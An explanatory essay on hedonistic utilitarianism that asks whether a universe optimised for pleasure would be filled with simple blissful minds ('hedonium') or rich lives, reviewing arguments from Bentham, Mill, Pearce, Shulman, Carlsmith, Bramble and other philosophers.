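# What a universe optimised for pleasure would look like, and whether a superintelligence could build it

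## What hedonistic utilitarianism asks for, and what technology changes

Hedonistic utilitarianism is the ethical theory that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting every being that can feel either. Jeremy Bentham gave the theory its classic statement in 1789, and John Stuart Mill defended a version of it in the 19th century. For most of its history, the theory's practical recommendations have been familiar ones, such as relieving poverty, treating prisoners humanely and not tormenting animals.

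Hedonistic utilitarianism may have very different implications for a civilisation that can design minds and draw on the energy of whole stars. The greatest total pleasure might then come from a future that contains enormous numbers of simple minds in bliss and nothing resembling a human life. Some people accept that conclusion, some take it as proof that the theory is false, and others keep the theory but doubt that simple minds would be the happiest. Much of the discussion assumes that the builder would be a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field.

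### Two claims and a sum

Hedonistic utilitarianism joins two claims that a person could hold separately. The first, hedonism, is that only pleasure is good in itself for a being and only pain is bad in itself. On this view, money, health and friendship matter only for the pleasure they bring and the pain they prevent. A complete egoist could accept hedonism, because it does not cover how people should treat each other. The second, utilitarian claim is that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total wellbeing, counting all beings. Someone who thinks that knowledge is also part of wellbeing could accept this second claim and include knowledge in the total.

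Put together, the two claims give a formula for the value V of an outcome:

V = Σᵢ ∫ vᵢ(t) dt

The letter i runs over every mind that ever exists in the outcome, whether human, animal or digital (running on a computer, if such a mind can be conscious). The valence vᵢ(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant mind i's experience is at time t. It is positive for pleasure, negative for pain, and zero for a neutral state or no experience. The integral adds up valence over a mind's life, so both intensity and duration count, and the sum Σ adds the lives together. An hour at +6 has the same hedonic value as six hours at +1, or as one hour at +1 in each of six minds. An hour at +6 and an hour at −6 cancel out.

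The formula leaves out much of what people care about, including what an experience is about, whether the mind's beliefs are true, whether the lives differ from one another, and whether anybody now alive survives to enjoy the result. It also does not discount pleasure for distance in time. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, an excerpt published in 2019, the British philosopher David Pearce concludes that, since a utilitarian may not discount the future, a way of vastly increasing pleasure would create a duty to work towards it now, even if success lay centuries or millennia away.

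Simple addition is also only one of several ways to value a population. Forethought's essay *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) discusses this total view alongside two alternatives. Critical-level views subtract a positive threshold from each life's wellbeing before adding, so lives below the threshold lower the total. Variable-value views combine the total with the average. Suppose the same resources could support either a billion minds with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or a trillion minds with a lifetime wellbeing of 1 each. The totals are 100 billion and 1 trillion, so the total view favours the trillion minds by a factor of ten. With a critical level of 2, the billion minds are worth 98 billion and the trillion are worth minus 1 trillion, even though every one of them is happy. A hedonist could hold either view. In what follows, hedonistic utilitarianism means the total view.

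### What makes an experience a pleasure

Adding up pleasures and pains makes sense only if they all fit on one scale. Everyday judgements suggest that they do. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Moen points out that people judge eating cookies more pleasant than eating bread, and a jammed finger more painful than a pinprick. Eating bread can also go from pleasant, for the first four slices, to neutral and then to painful. But the experiences on this scale have little in common. Moen quotes the philosopher Fred Feldman, who contrasts the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cold, invigorating pleasure of a beer on a hot day. Philosophers call the question of what unites such different experiences the heterogeneity problem.

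One answer is that pleasure is a felt quality, so sunbathing and beer both cause the same good feeling, along with much else. Heathwood (2006), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, rejects this because introspection reveals no such common feeling. Heathwood adds that a felt quality would not explain why pain is the opposite of pleasure, since middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo feel different without being opposites. Moen's own theory, dimensionalism, is meant to answer both objections while keeping pleasantness inside the experience. On this theory, pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension along which experiences vary, much as sounds vary in loudness, and a drum and a flute can be equally loud while sounding nothing alike.

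Heathwood instead explains pleasure through desire. A sensation is a pleasure if the person who has it wants to be feeling it for its own sake. "For its own sake" is needed because someone cleaning a wound with alcohol may want the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting still hurts. On this account, pleasure and pain are opposites because wanting to feel something is the opposite of wanting not to feel it. The account also puts them on a common scale, since desires vary in strength.

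Moen objects that this gets the order of explanation backwards. We desire pancakes because they taste good, but if tasting good is just being desired, their taste can't explain why we desire them. A desire theorist can partly answer this by distinguishing two desires. The desire to go and get pancakes can depend on expecting a different desire, the one for their taste while eating them. On this account, nothing further explains why the eater wants the taste, which Heathwood accepts and Moen finds unsatisfying. Moen's other counterexample is harder to dismiss, because it seems possible to feel a mild pleasure without caring whether it continues.

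Other views explain pleasure by an attitude of liking or enjoyment. Moen cites the philosopher L. W. Sumner, who holds that pleasures have in common only that we take some positive attitude towards them, and Heathwood attributes more specific versions to Feldman and Richard Hall. In Heathwood's account, liking differs from wanting because people can want what is not the case but can like only what they believe to be the case. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held a related view. In *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, Shaver (2016) interprets this as the view that a pleasure is a feeling that appears desirable, considered purely as a feeling, to the person who has it. Sidgwick would not measure pleasure and pain by the strength of the accompanying impulse, because a strong impulse can accompany a feeling that is barely painful, if at all, as when tickling provokes a strong urge to make it stop.

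These philosophers were writing about people, but their theories require different things of a designed mind. If pleasure is a felt quality, the mind needs only consciousness and that quality, not memory, thought or a sense of self. If pleasure depends on desire, the mind must also be able to want its own present experience. Heathwood counts merely being in favour of something as desire, so quite a simple mind might qualify. But a feeling that the mind did not want would add nothing to the total pleasure, however many copies of it existed. Accounts that involve belief, or an appearance of desirability, require more, because the mind must in some way represent its experience and evaluate it.

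The theories also imply different ways for an engineer to raise valence. On a felt-quality view, the engineer would have to intensify a feeling. On a desire view, it would be enough to strengthen the desire for the feeling without changing the feeling itself, which many hedonists would regard as a trick.

### Why the theories of wellbeing agree today and may not later

Hedonism has two main rivals as an account of what makes a life go well. Preference-satisfaction theories hold that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Pluralism about wellbeing, which Forethought and many philosophers call the objective list view, holds that goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty benefit a being in themselves, alongside pleasure. If Heathwood's account of pleasure is right, however, one form of hedonism is a version of preference-satisfaction theory. Heathwood welcomes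 this result, while Moen counts it against the account.

In practice, the three theories of wellbeing have seldom required different policies. Forethought gives two reasons. First, most of the help people can give each other, such as money, education and better health, serves a person's pleasures, projects and friendships alike. Second, the things on the pluralist's list usually improve experience too. People with friends, for example, tend to enjoy their lives more. A charity can therefore decide whether to fund a clinic without settling which theory is correct.

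Both reasons depend on the kind of creature that now exists. Human pleasure is tied to food, company, achievement and so on, and nobody can supply much of it for long without supplying some of these other things. A civilisation that designs minds could separate them. It could make what Forethought calls "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. It could make beings whose preferences are trivially easy to satisfy, but who have little or no positive experience when they are satisfied. Or it could use the same resources for long lives of striving, understanding and love.

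The theories now rank these futures differently, and the gaps may be huge. A pluralist might think a universe of happiness machines lacks almost everything of value, while a hedonist might think a universe of rich lives wastes vast resources that could have supported happiness machines. This disagreement makes little difference to the funding of a clinic, but it could determine whether a future achieves most of its potential value or hardly any.

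### From legislation to engineering

Bentham was not considering such a choice. BLTC Research, a group associated with Pearce's campaign to abolish suffering, describes him as a trained lawyer concerned with the legislative problems of early industrial England. Pearce likewise says that the founders of classical utilitarianism meant it for legislators, and that readers have long treated its "felicific calculus", the arithmetic of pleasures and pains, as impossible to carry out. A legislator can change prices, punishments and schools, but has to take as given the minds that respond to them and roughly how many of those minds there are.

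Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. The philosopher assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay would forgo around 10¹⁴ possible lives. Simulated people would need far fewer resources, so many more could exist. Bostrom assumed that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The loss would then be about 10³⁸ lives per century, or 10²⁹ per second. The inputs are rough, and the larger figure presupposes that simulated people would be conscious, but even on the smaller one, the present population would be a negligible share of the total.

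Bostrom's simulated people still had experiences like ours. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, also considered different kinds of minds. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), he observed that a designer could strip conscious software down to the features that produce the most pleasure from a given amount of computing hardware. He called computing matter optimised for maximum pleasure per unit of energy "hedonium", and its counterpart for pain "dolorium". If a civilisation devoted even a modest share of a galaxy to either, ordinary human and animal life would account for very little of the total pleasure and pain.

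The word "hedonium" was in use by 2010. A note dated 9 June that year on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, mentions an article with that title, along with the synonym "orgasmium". EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Hedonium* credits Shulman with introducing the word in 2012, but Shulman's contribution was to define it precisely in terms of energy. "Dolorium" may well be Shulman's own coinage, since the post introduces it as the mirror image of hedonium.

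"Utilitronium" is the broader term, for matter arranged to produce the most of whatever a theory values. It is not known who coined it. A user called PeerInfinity created LessWrong's page on it on 7 June 2010, remarking that the concept was hard to find by searching but had appeared in comments on the site. Utilitronium need not feel anything. The AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* entry gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, for which utilitronium would be paperclips. According to the same entry, no uniform arrangement of matter is best for more complex values. For hedonists, utilitronium is hedonium, and Pearce's phrase "utilitronium shockwave" refers to self-replicating probes spreading such matter outwards at close to the speed of light.

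Hedonists disagree about whether they should want that shockwave, and there are several competing ideals. Its supporters would fill the universe with simple minds, each as blissful as its share of matter and energy allows. Other hedonists expect the greatest pleasure to come from rich experience involving thought, memory, other people or art, so their ideal universe would be full of novels and conversation. Pearce proposes "gradients of bliss", in which intelligent beings still have better and worse moments to guide them, but even the worst are more pleasant than the best that humans now feel. Pluralists want worlds that also contain knowledge, friendship or beauty, even at some loss of pleasure. Negative utilitarians give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. Pearce, who is one of them, argues on the website HedWeb that their view would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy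 a blissful civilisation to make utilitronium.

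## The case for filling the universe with simple, blissful minds

A hedonistic utilitarian needs only a few further premises to conclude that a civilisation should turn as much of the universe as it can into hedonium. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so only pleasure and pain count, and they add up.
2. A civilisation can only ever reach a finite amount of matter and energy.
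3. Some designs for a mind yield more pleasure per unit of energy than others.
4. Many human faculties use energy without adding to pleasure, so a design that leaves them out yields more.
5. The civilisation should therefore find the design with the highest yield and repeat it everywhere.

The ethical claims are all in the first premise, which combines hedonism, the rule that value is a sum, and the assumption that the billionth copy of a blissful mind adds as much value as the first. The other premises are factual claims about physics, brains and engineering, so a hedonist could reject them without giving up hedonism.

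The result might be a universe of tiny devices, each reproducing the experience of an enlightened monk at the height of bliss. Pearce's utilitronium shockwave would spread this fairly uniform matter across our galaxy, then the Local Cluster of galaxies, then the Local Supercluster. The accelerating expansion of the universe would probably put matter beyond that out of reach even for utopian technology, though Pearce adds that cosmology is still in flux. This limit matters to the argument because choosing between kinds of mind is necessary only if energy is limited, so that any energy used for one mind is unavailable to others.

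### Pleasure per joule

Suppose that a rich mind, with memories, friends and a taste for novels, produces 10 units of pleasure per second and runs on 100 watts. A pared-down mind, which does nothing but feel one simple pleasure, produces 5 units per second and runs on 1 watt. These numbers are invented, since nobody can yet measure the pleasure of a designed mind. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so dividing each mind's pleasure per second by its watts gives its pleasure per joule.

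| | Rich mind | Pared-down mind |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure per second | 10 units | 5 units |
| Power | 100 watts | 1 watt |
| Pleasure per joule | 0.1 units | 5 units |
| Pleasure per second from 100 watts | 10 units | 500 units |

The rich mind is the happier of the two, so someone who had to live as one of them, and cared only about their own pleasure, should choose it. But the power that runs one rich mind can run a hundred pared-down minds, which together feel fifty times as much pleasure. The hundred would match the rich mind even if each felt only 0.1 units per second, a hundredth of what the rich mind feels. Hedonium produces the most happiness for the power used, but each hedonium mind need not be as happy as a single mind could be.

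The numbers also illustrate Shulman's point that a modest share of hedonium could dominate the total. A civilisation that gave 2% of its energy to pared-down minds and 98% to rich ones would get slightly over half its pleasure from the pared-down minds. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman notes that present life is far from the limit. The Sun puts out many times more energy than all life on Earth uses, and only part of what life uses powers animals' nervous systems.

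The example also gives a test for each faculty. Suppose an engineer could give the pared-down mind a memory for an extra 0.1 watts. The memory is worth having only if it raises the mind's pleasure by more than 0.5 units per second, because the same power could otherwise run more of the pared-down minds, which produce 5 units per joule. Defenders of hedonium would accept memory or novels that passed this test, but they expect both to fail it.

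Pleasure and pain evolved to steer animals towards survival and reproduction, not to make them feel as much pleasure as possible. Shulman suggests that an orgasm may feel less good than a deadly injury feels bad because an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it is likely to gain from one act of sex. An engineer who wanted only pleasure would not need to control behaviour this way, and could set pleasure to its maximum.

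Much of what surrounds pleasure in humans also looks dispensable. Jack Thompson (2026), in *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, describes a mind with only what a happy experience requires, and sees no reason to assume it must be complex. People tend to laugh when they are pleased, for example, but many animals can't laugh, and it would be odd to conclude that their pleasure doesn't count. Thompson admits that nobody has a design for such a mind. He also rejects the plan to fill the universe with such minds, and would make them only where doing so takes few resources and doesn't displace much else of value.

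Pain provides better evidence that good and bad feelings can be separated from the rest of experience. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2023), in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, discusses patients who, on morphine or after certain brain operations, still feel the sensation of an injury but no longer find it bad. Rawlette concludes that pain normally has at least two parts, a bodily sensation and a feeling of badness. If pleasure works in the same way, an engineer might be able to keep the good feeling and remove everything else. But these patients show only that the sensation can occur without the badness. Hedonium requires a good feeling with almost no other experience, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

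Hedonium would also have overheads. Pearce argues that uniform reward is incompatible with intelligence, which depends on responding differently to good and bad stimuli. So hedonium could not repair itself or plan its own expansion, and something else would have to. If unconscious machinery used half a watt for every pared-down mind, the yield in the example would fall from 5 units per joule to about 3.3. That is still 33 times the yield of the rich mind, so the result would reverse only if overheads were very large or the rich mind were much more efficient than in the example.

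### Whether we can feel that pleasure is good

This arithmetic will not persuade someone who thinks friendship is good in itself, so the defender also needs an argument for hedonism. A modest one appeals to simplicity. In *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, Nelson (2020) defends a theory that combines the felt-quality view of pleasure with simple addition over a life. Nelson argues that this theory is simpler than its rivals, but allows that simplicity can only break a tie between otherwise equally plausible theories. Because the theory is only about wellbeing, it also does not imply that anyone should create more lives.

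Rawlette's argument is much more ambitious. She imagines a scientist listing all the qualities in human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which the scientist can describe only as "good" and "bad". Rawlette argues that we get our concepts of good and bad from these feelings. On her view, we know that pleasure is good because we feel its goodness, and to be good in itself means to have that felt quality. She calls this view analytic hedonism because it makes hedonism true by definition.

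G. E. Moore made the classic objection to definitions of this kind in 1903, arguing that whatever descriptive property we pick, it remains an open question whether things with that property are good. "Is pleasure good?" seems to be a real question in a way that "Is pleasure pleasant?" is not. More recently, Allan Gibbard has added that if "good" and "pleasant" meant the same, "Not all that is pleasant is good" would be as incoherent as "Not all that is pleasant is pleasant". Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. On her view, a torturer's pleasure is bad overall, because a taste for cruelty does so much harm, but the feeling itself is as good as any other that is equally pleasant. She thinks nobody can coherently claim that pleasant feelings are in themselves bad in every way.

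That reply may show that pleasure is good in some way, which few people deny, but it does much less to show that nothing else is good. "Knowledge is good in itself" sounds coherent even to people who think it false, whereas on Rawlette's definition of "good" it attributes a feeling to something that isn't a feeling.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more general objection in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022). He grants that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we know this feel directly, as we know what red looks like to us. But this tells us only what the experience is like. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing is good or bad, can agree that pleasure feels good and that nobody could be mistaken about this, and still deny that anyone has a reason to promote it. Rawlette can answer the nihilist with her definition of goodness, but her answer then depends entirely on that definition,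 and examining our own pleasure can't show us whether a definition is correct.

Carlsmith illustrates this with a physicist who has refused, in writing, to enter an experience machine, which feeds people pleasant illusions. A neighbour drugs her and puts her in one anyway. A witness is convinced that this is wrong, and equally convinced that the pleasure of a hot bath is good. Why should the witness keep the second conviction and drop the first? Saying that the witness feels the bath's pleasantness directly helps only if the witness already accepts that goodness is nothing but pleasantness.

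Carlsmith is right that introspection alone does not single out pleasure. This doesn't refute hedonism, and he thinks there are other interesting arguments for it. But it means that hedonists, like everyone else, have to weigh their theory against people's considered judgements. One of the most common is that a universe full of hedonium would be a terrible waste.

### Why the picture repels people

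Utilitarians struggled with this reaction before anyone proposed hedonium. In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), the utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart considered the idea that a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher. If so, he reasoned, we ought to reduce the human population through contraception, leaving just enough people to protect millions of placid sheep from predators. The same argument could apply to contented fish or beetles.

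The standard hedonist way to avoid such conclusions was to count the later pleasure that an activity leads to, which Bentham called its "fecundity". Bentham thought the game of pushpin was as good as poetry if both gave the same quantity of pleasure. But a hedonist can still recommend poetry, because players tire of pushpin, while readers of poetry keep their interest for life and may become more sensitive to other people. Similarly, a discontented scientist may be worth more to the world than a contented idler, because the scientist's discoveries can make millions of others content.

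Smart thought that new technology could undermine this defence. The psychologists Olds and Milner had put electrodes into rats' brains and let the animals switch on the current with a lever. When the electrode was in certain regions, rats neglected their food and in some cases pressed the lever every few seconds for hours. Smart imagined a man of the future who does his full share of work, then goes home for a few hours of electrode pleasure with no ill effects. This pleasure would be so great, and so easy to repeat, that it would not matter whether it led to other pleasures. Smart concluded that a pure hedonist would have to regard a society of such people as the goal of all our efforts.

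Few readers will want to join that society. Smart explained this by distinguishing being contented in a state from being contented at the prospect of it. The electrode operator would not change places with anyone, and neither would we once we had started. But at present we want to write a book or get into a cricket team, and would be dismayed to learn that we were to become electrode operators tomorrow. Smart thought we hesitate to call the operator happy because calling someone happy partly expresses approval of their state. He did not claim that this hesitation is a mistake, and he thought that whether to prefer the electrodes comes down to an ultimate difference in attitude.

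Later defenders are less neutral and argue that people are reacting to the wrong picture. HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism* blames the image of the rat that stimulates its own brain until it dies of self-neglect. Human subjects who have stimulated their own brains in laboratories have not done the same, at least with the electrode placements used so far. *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits Nick Bostrom with a similar point about wireheading, the direct production of pleasure in the brain. The argument is that the nearest things we know, drugs and pornography, are tawdry and shallow, but wireheading done well would be neither.

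Carlsmith, who says he is not a hedonist, makes this point more vividly than most hedonists do. He writes that optimal pleasure would be, from the inside, "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love", and far beyond that. He thinks it foolish to scorn such an experience because the word "pleasure" sounds shallow. But his description raises a problem for the efficiency argument, because a mind with no memory or companions might not be able to feel anything like victory or love. If it can't, Carlsmith is describing a richer mind that needs more resources than the one chosen for its pleasure per joule.

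Pearce attributes the lack of enthusiasm for utilitronium partly to a fear of losing oneself. If someone's matter became utilitronium, the undifferentiated bliss would not seem to be theirs. Yet people rarely complain that an orgasm lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it, and Pearce expects utilitronium to feel more sublime than that. He still doubts that the prospect can motivate anyone except a rare kind of systematiser drawn to its simplicity.

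These replies address the worry about how hedonium would feel, but they don't answer someone who accepts that it would feel sublime and objects to losing everything else. Some defenders attribute that objection to a more general error they call "value conflation", which means mistaking something that usually accompanies what we want for the thing itself. Suppose Jack wants as much money as possible and has to choose between two piles of banknotes that are too far away to read. He takes the larger pile, but it contains $1 bills and the smaller one contains $100 bills. If Jack came from a country with only $1 bills, he might struggle even to understand the warning that a smaller pile could be worth more.

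On this diagnosis, people who object that hedonium isn't human are making Jack's mistake. If our descendants became a new species after a million years of genetic change, we would still care whether they were happy, so the capacity to feel is what really matters to us. Our view of variety is supposed to be another example of this mistake. Variety usually keeps us from getting bored, so we assume a varied experience is more enjoyable than an unvaried one, such as ten seconds on one beach, even when we are told it is no more pleasant.

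The defender then compares two lives of equal length. One is the ordinary, fairly happy life of a middle-class American. The other is spent entirely in a chair, staring at a blank wall, with the greatest possible valence at every moment. Leaving aside what either person does for others, the defender thinks we should prefer the second life once we stop confusing variety with enjoyment. The defender gets from this life to hedonium by replacing the person in the chair with a member of the future species, and then with one conscious unit among countless others like it.

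This comparison depends on what "valence" means. The defender explains it by having people give higher numbers to the moments of their lives they would rather relive. But a mother might rather relive the birth of her child than a much more pleasant afternoon in the bath, because of what the birth meant to her, so the life with the highest numbers might not be the most pleasant. If valence means pleasantness, the life at the wall is certainly more pleasant, but the two sides disagree about whether that makes it better. A ranking of moments also isn't a ranking of lives, since people who would put their wedding day at the top of the list may not want to live through it 20,000 times.

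Jack's case also differs from ours in that he can count the money and find out that he was wrong. Someone who values variety for its own sake can't check their view this way, because adding up the pleasure settles the question only for people who already think pleasure is all that matters.

### From experiences to a sum

Some defenders argue more abstractly that variety could not matter in itself. If we prefer one outcome to another, some difference between them must explain our preference. They claim that a complete account of everyone's conscious experiences describes an outcome completely, so any relevant difference must be a difference in experiences. They infer that the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its separate experiences. If it also mattered how the experiences fitted together, that would be a further fact beyond the experiences, and in their view there are no such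 facts.

Many people would reject the claim that experiences describe everything. Two people could have identical experiences of friendship when only one of them has any friends. But the inference fails even if the claim is true. Call the experiences in an outcome e₁, e₂ and so on up to eₙ. If they describe the outcome completely, then its value is some function of them:

V = f(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

The defender needs the much stronger conclusion that this function is a sum:

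V = v(e₁) + v(e₂) + … + v(eₙ)

Many other functions use the same information. Suppose one outcome contains four identical experiences and another contains four different ones, all with a valence of 5. A theory that only adds up valence gives both outcomes a value of 20. A theory that adds one extra point for each kind of experience gives them 21 and 24. The second theory also relies only on the experiences, since anyone with the full list can count the kinds. Similarly, the notes determine a tune completely, but nobody judges a tune by scoring each note and adding up the scores.

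To add up the value of experiences, the defender has to assume something like separability, the principle that what an experience contributes does not depend on which other experiences exist. The defender can argue that a blissful mind feels no worse when another mind a galaxy away feels the same thing, so its bliss should be worth no less. This is a good reason to think that the experience is just as good for the mind that has it. But someone who values variety can accept that and still hold that a universe of identical experiences is poorer, even though nobody in it is worse off. This disagreement is about ethics, and a complete description of the universe would not resolve it.

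Rawlette offers reasons for caring about pleasure wherever it occurs. She says that pain feels like something anyone who can help ought to stop, and that the feeling contains no reference to any particular person who should act on it. She also thinks that a person is most plausibly just a web of connected experiences, desires and beliefs. If so, we have no deeper tie to our own future pleasures that gives us more reason to promote them than to promote a stranger's.

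These reasons support giving equal pleasures equal weight, but an average does that too, not only a total. In the invented example, a civilisation that wanted the highest average pleasure would run only rich minds, at 10 units per second each, and no pared-down minds, at 5.

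## The case that the most pleasant minds would live rich lives

A hedonist can aim for the greatest total pleasure and still hope for more than hedonium. Literature, love and conversation would survive in a universe optimised for pleasure if they turned out to be the best way of producing it. Mill argued that such pleasures are better in kind than bodily ones. The philosopher Ben Bramble argues that only new pleasures make a life better, and that love and learning supply far more of them. Complex minds may also be able to feel more pleasure than simple ones.

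### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill's critics thought that a theory with no higher end than pleasure was "worthy only of swine". In his reply, as Crisp and Kringelbach (2017) describe it in *Higher and Lower Pleasures Revisited*, Mill accepted the usual utilitarian reasons for preferring mental pleasures, such as that they last longer, but thought that some kinds of pleasure are also more valuable than others. He argued that we judge everything else by quality as well as quantity, so it would be absurd to judge pleasure by quantity alone.

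Mill's test was to ask competent judges, meaning people who know both kinds of pleasure. Davies, in *Rethinking 'Higher' and 'Lower' Pleasures*, quotes a demanding version. The judges must choose the higher pleasure even though it brings more discontent, and must refuse to give it up for any quantity of the lower pleasure they are capable of feeling. Plato had used a similar test in the *Republic*, where Socrates trusts philosophers to rank pleasures because they have tried them all, and calculates that a philosopher-king's life is 729 times as pleasant as a tyrant's. Mill's claim is much stronger, since by Socrates' figure 730 tyrants would together have more pleasure than one philosopher-king.

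*Mill's Higher Pleasures and the Choice of Character* (1992) states a dilemma for Mill's claim. If higher pleasures are better because they contain more pleasure, the distinction between higher and lower pleasures is unnecessary. If they are better for some other reason, something besides pleasure matters and Mill is no longer a consistent hedonist. In the formula for total value, quality is either already part of valence or a second term.

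Crisp and Kringelbach read Mill as a consistent hedonist. On their reading, "quantity" means the intensity of a sensation, and quality is one of the other things that make an experience pleasant. Mill took great pleasure in Weber's opera *Oberon* while recovering from depression, and that experience could be more pleasant than drinking lemonade on a hot day even if the taste of lemonade is the more intense sensation. But on this reading, a universe optimised for pleasure would still have no reason to include *Oberon* if something else produced more pleasure per joule.

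Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, treats the quality and quantity of pleasure as separate properties that people can trade off, as they do with wine, and argues that this is compatible with hedonism. This view would give rich lives some advantage, but perhaps not enough. In the earlier invented example, pared-down minds produced fifty times as much pleasure per joule as rich ones, so a unit of rich pleasure would have to be worth more than fifty units of the simple kind for rich minds to be the better use of energy.

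### Haydn and the oyster

An optimiser would not replace rich lives with simple pleasures if no quantity of those pleasures could match them. The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart held in *The Nature of Existence* (1927) that a large enough quantity could. Kraut's *Oysters and Experience Machines* (2017) describes his comparison between a million years of the best human life and an "oyster-like" life, which has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better.

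Roger Crisp offered a more tempting version of the human life in 1997, in a passage that BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reproduces. A soul in heaven can be born either as the composer Joseph Haydn, who will be successful and cheerful and die at 77, or as an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. An angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as the soul likes. If Haydn enjoyed 100 units of pleasure a year and the oyster 0.1, the oyster's total pleasure would overtake his after 77,000 years.

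Some utilitarians accept the angel's offer, as in the blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32*, subtitled "Be An Eternal Oyster". Kraut takes Haydn's side and describes four ways to defend it. The oyster's pleasures might not accumulate, because it doesn't think of itself as something that will exist tomorrow. They might stop being good for it after a few days or years, or they might add less and less value, so that the total never passes a ceiling. The fourth defence, which Kraut believes, is that human goods belong to a higher order, so no number of days of bland pleasure could match them, just as a student who writes many C papers is still a worse student than one who writes fewer A papers.

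All four replies change how pleasure adds up, so a hedonistic utilitarian who simply sums it can't use them. For example, the oyster's poor sense of time doesn't affect the total, which would be the same if a new oyster felt each day's pleasure.

*Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, 2015) makes the idea of a higher order more precise. One good is weakly superior to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and strongly superior if any amount of it, however small, is better than any amount of the other. A hedonist might apply this to the value of pleasures and say that enough oyster hours would be more pleasant than Haydn's life but still less good. The hedonist would then have to give up the principle that more pleasure is always better. They might instead keep the principle by saying that no number of oyster hours could be as pleasant as Haydn's life.

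That alternative would rescue Mill's hedonism, but it doesn't fit the formula for total value. Suppose Haydn's life has a finite hedonic value H, and each oyster hour has a small positive hedonic value h. Then n oyster hours outweigh Haydn's life as soon as n > H/h, so his life is better than any number of oyster hours only if H is infinite. Riley (2008), in *Millian Qualitative Superiorities and Utilitarianism, Part I*, argues that hedonists who believe in higher pleasures must regard them as infinitely superior. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz deny that superiority requires infinite value, and they question Riley's argument that hedonists must add up value in this simple way. But the total view does add it up this way, so on that view a superior pleasure must have infinite value.

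Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a troubling result for anyone choosing between designs for a mind. Suppose an engineer turns Haydn's mind into the oyster's through a long series of changes, each of which makes its pleasures only slightly worse. If Haydn's pleasures are superior to the oyster's, then somewhere in the series there are two neighbouring designs such that enough of the better one outweighs any amount of the worse one. A very slight dulling of a violin's sound might then be a loss that no number of extra minds could make up for. This is a reason either to reject superiority or to conclude that it is a less radical difference than it sounds.

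Mill's judges can't settle the question for designed minds, because they are human and he asks them only about amounts of pleasure that humans can feel. No human has felt the pleasure that hedonium would produce, and a mind that had felt only that pleasure couldn't compare it with opera. An engineer might build a mind that could try both. But if that mind chose opera while admitting it was less pleasant, its choice would be evidence that something other than pleasure matters.

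### Whether repeated pleasures count

Bramble's argument from novelty begins with Porky, a human being invented by Feldman, who spends many years in a pigsty engaged in obscene sexual activities, which he greatly enjoys. He has no friends and no interesting knowledge, but he is never lonely, bored or ill. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) accepts that Porky's life, however long it lasts, is low in wellbeing compared with a normal human life. Bramble wants to explain this by appealing only to pleasure and pain.

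Bramble explains this partly by arguing that purely repeated pleasures, whose pleasantness has nothing qualitatively new about it, add nothing in themselves to the wellbeing of a whole life. He argues that bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while the pleasures of love, learning and art keep changing. Coming to love one person feels different from coming to love another. Learning algebra is unlike learning to ride a bike, and enjoying *Vertigo* is unlike enjoying *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Heathwood objected that Porky could keep moving to new farms and new animals, but Bramble thinks these would mostly be new ways of getting the same pleasure.

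It is hard to believe that a cup of coffee adds nothing to someone's life just because they have enjoyed one exactly like it before. Bramble replies that many such pleasures are not pure repeats, since a new café or topic of conversation can change how the coffee feels. He adds that pure repeats, which he calls "a sort of oil for our joints", can still relax people, cheer them up and keep them going until the next new pleasure.

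Bramble thinks this is still hedonism, because his theory makes wellbeing depend only on how pleasures and pains feel, and he sees no reason why only their degree should count. But if two pleasures are equally strong and only the new one improves a life, novelty seems to be a second source of value. In *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, Van der Deijl (2018) argues that hedonist replies to cases like Porky's either fail or depart from hedonism, and proposes counting novelty as a good alongside pleasure. Whether or not it is hedonism, Bramble's rule conflicts with the total view, which gives the hundredth identical hour of bliss as much value as the first.

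*Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False* (2019) raises a further difficulty about pain. If repeated pains make a life worse but repeated pleasures don't make it better, Bramble's theory is implausibly asymmetric. If repeated pains don't count either, a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering. For example, suppose twins have each felt the same pleasures and pains once, and then one relives her best day forever while the other relives her worst. Neither repetition would affect how well her life goes. Bramble seems committed to this result, because his own summary of his theory treats pleasures and pains alike.

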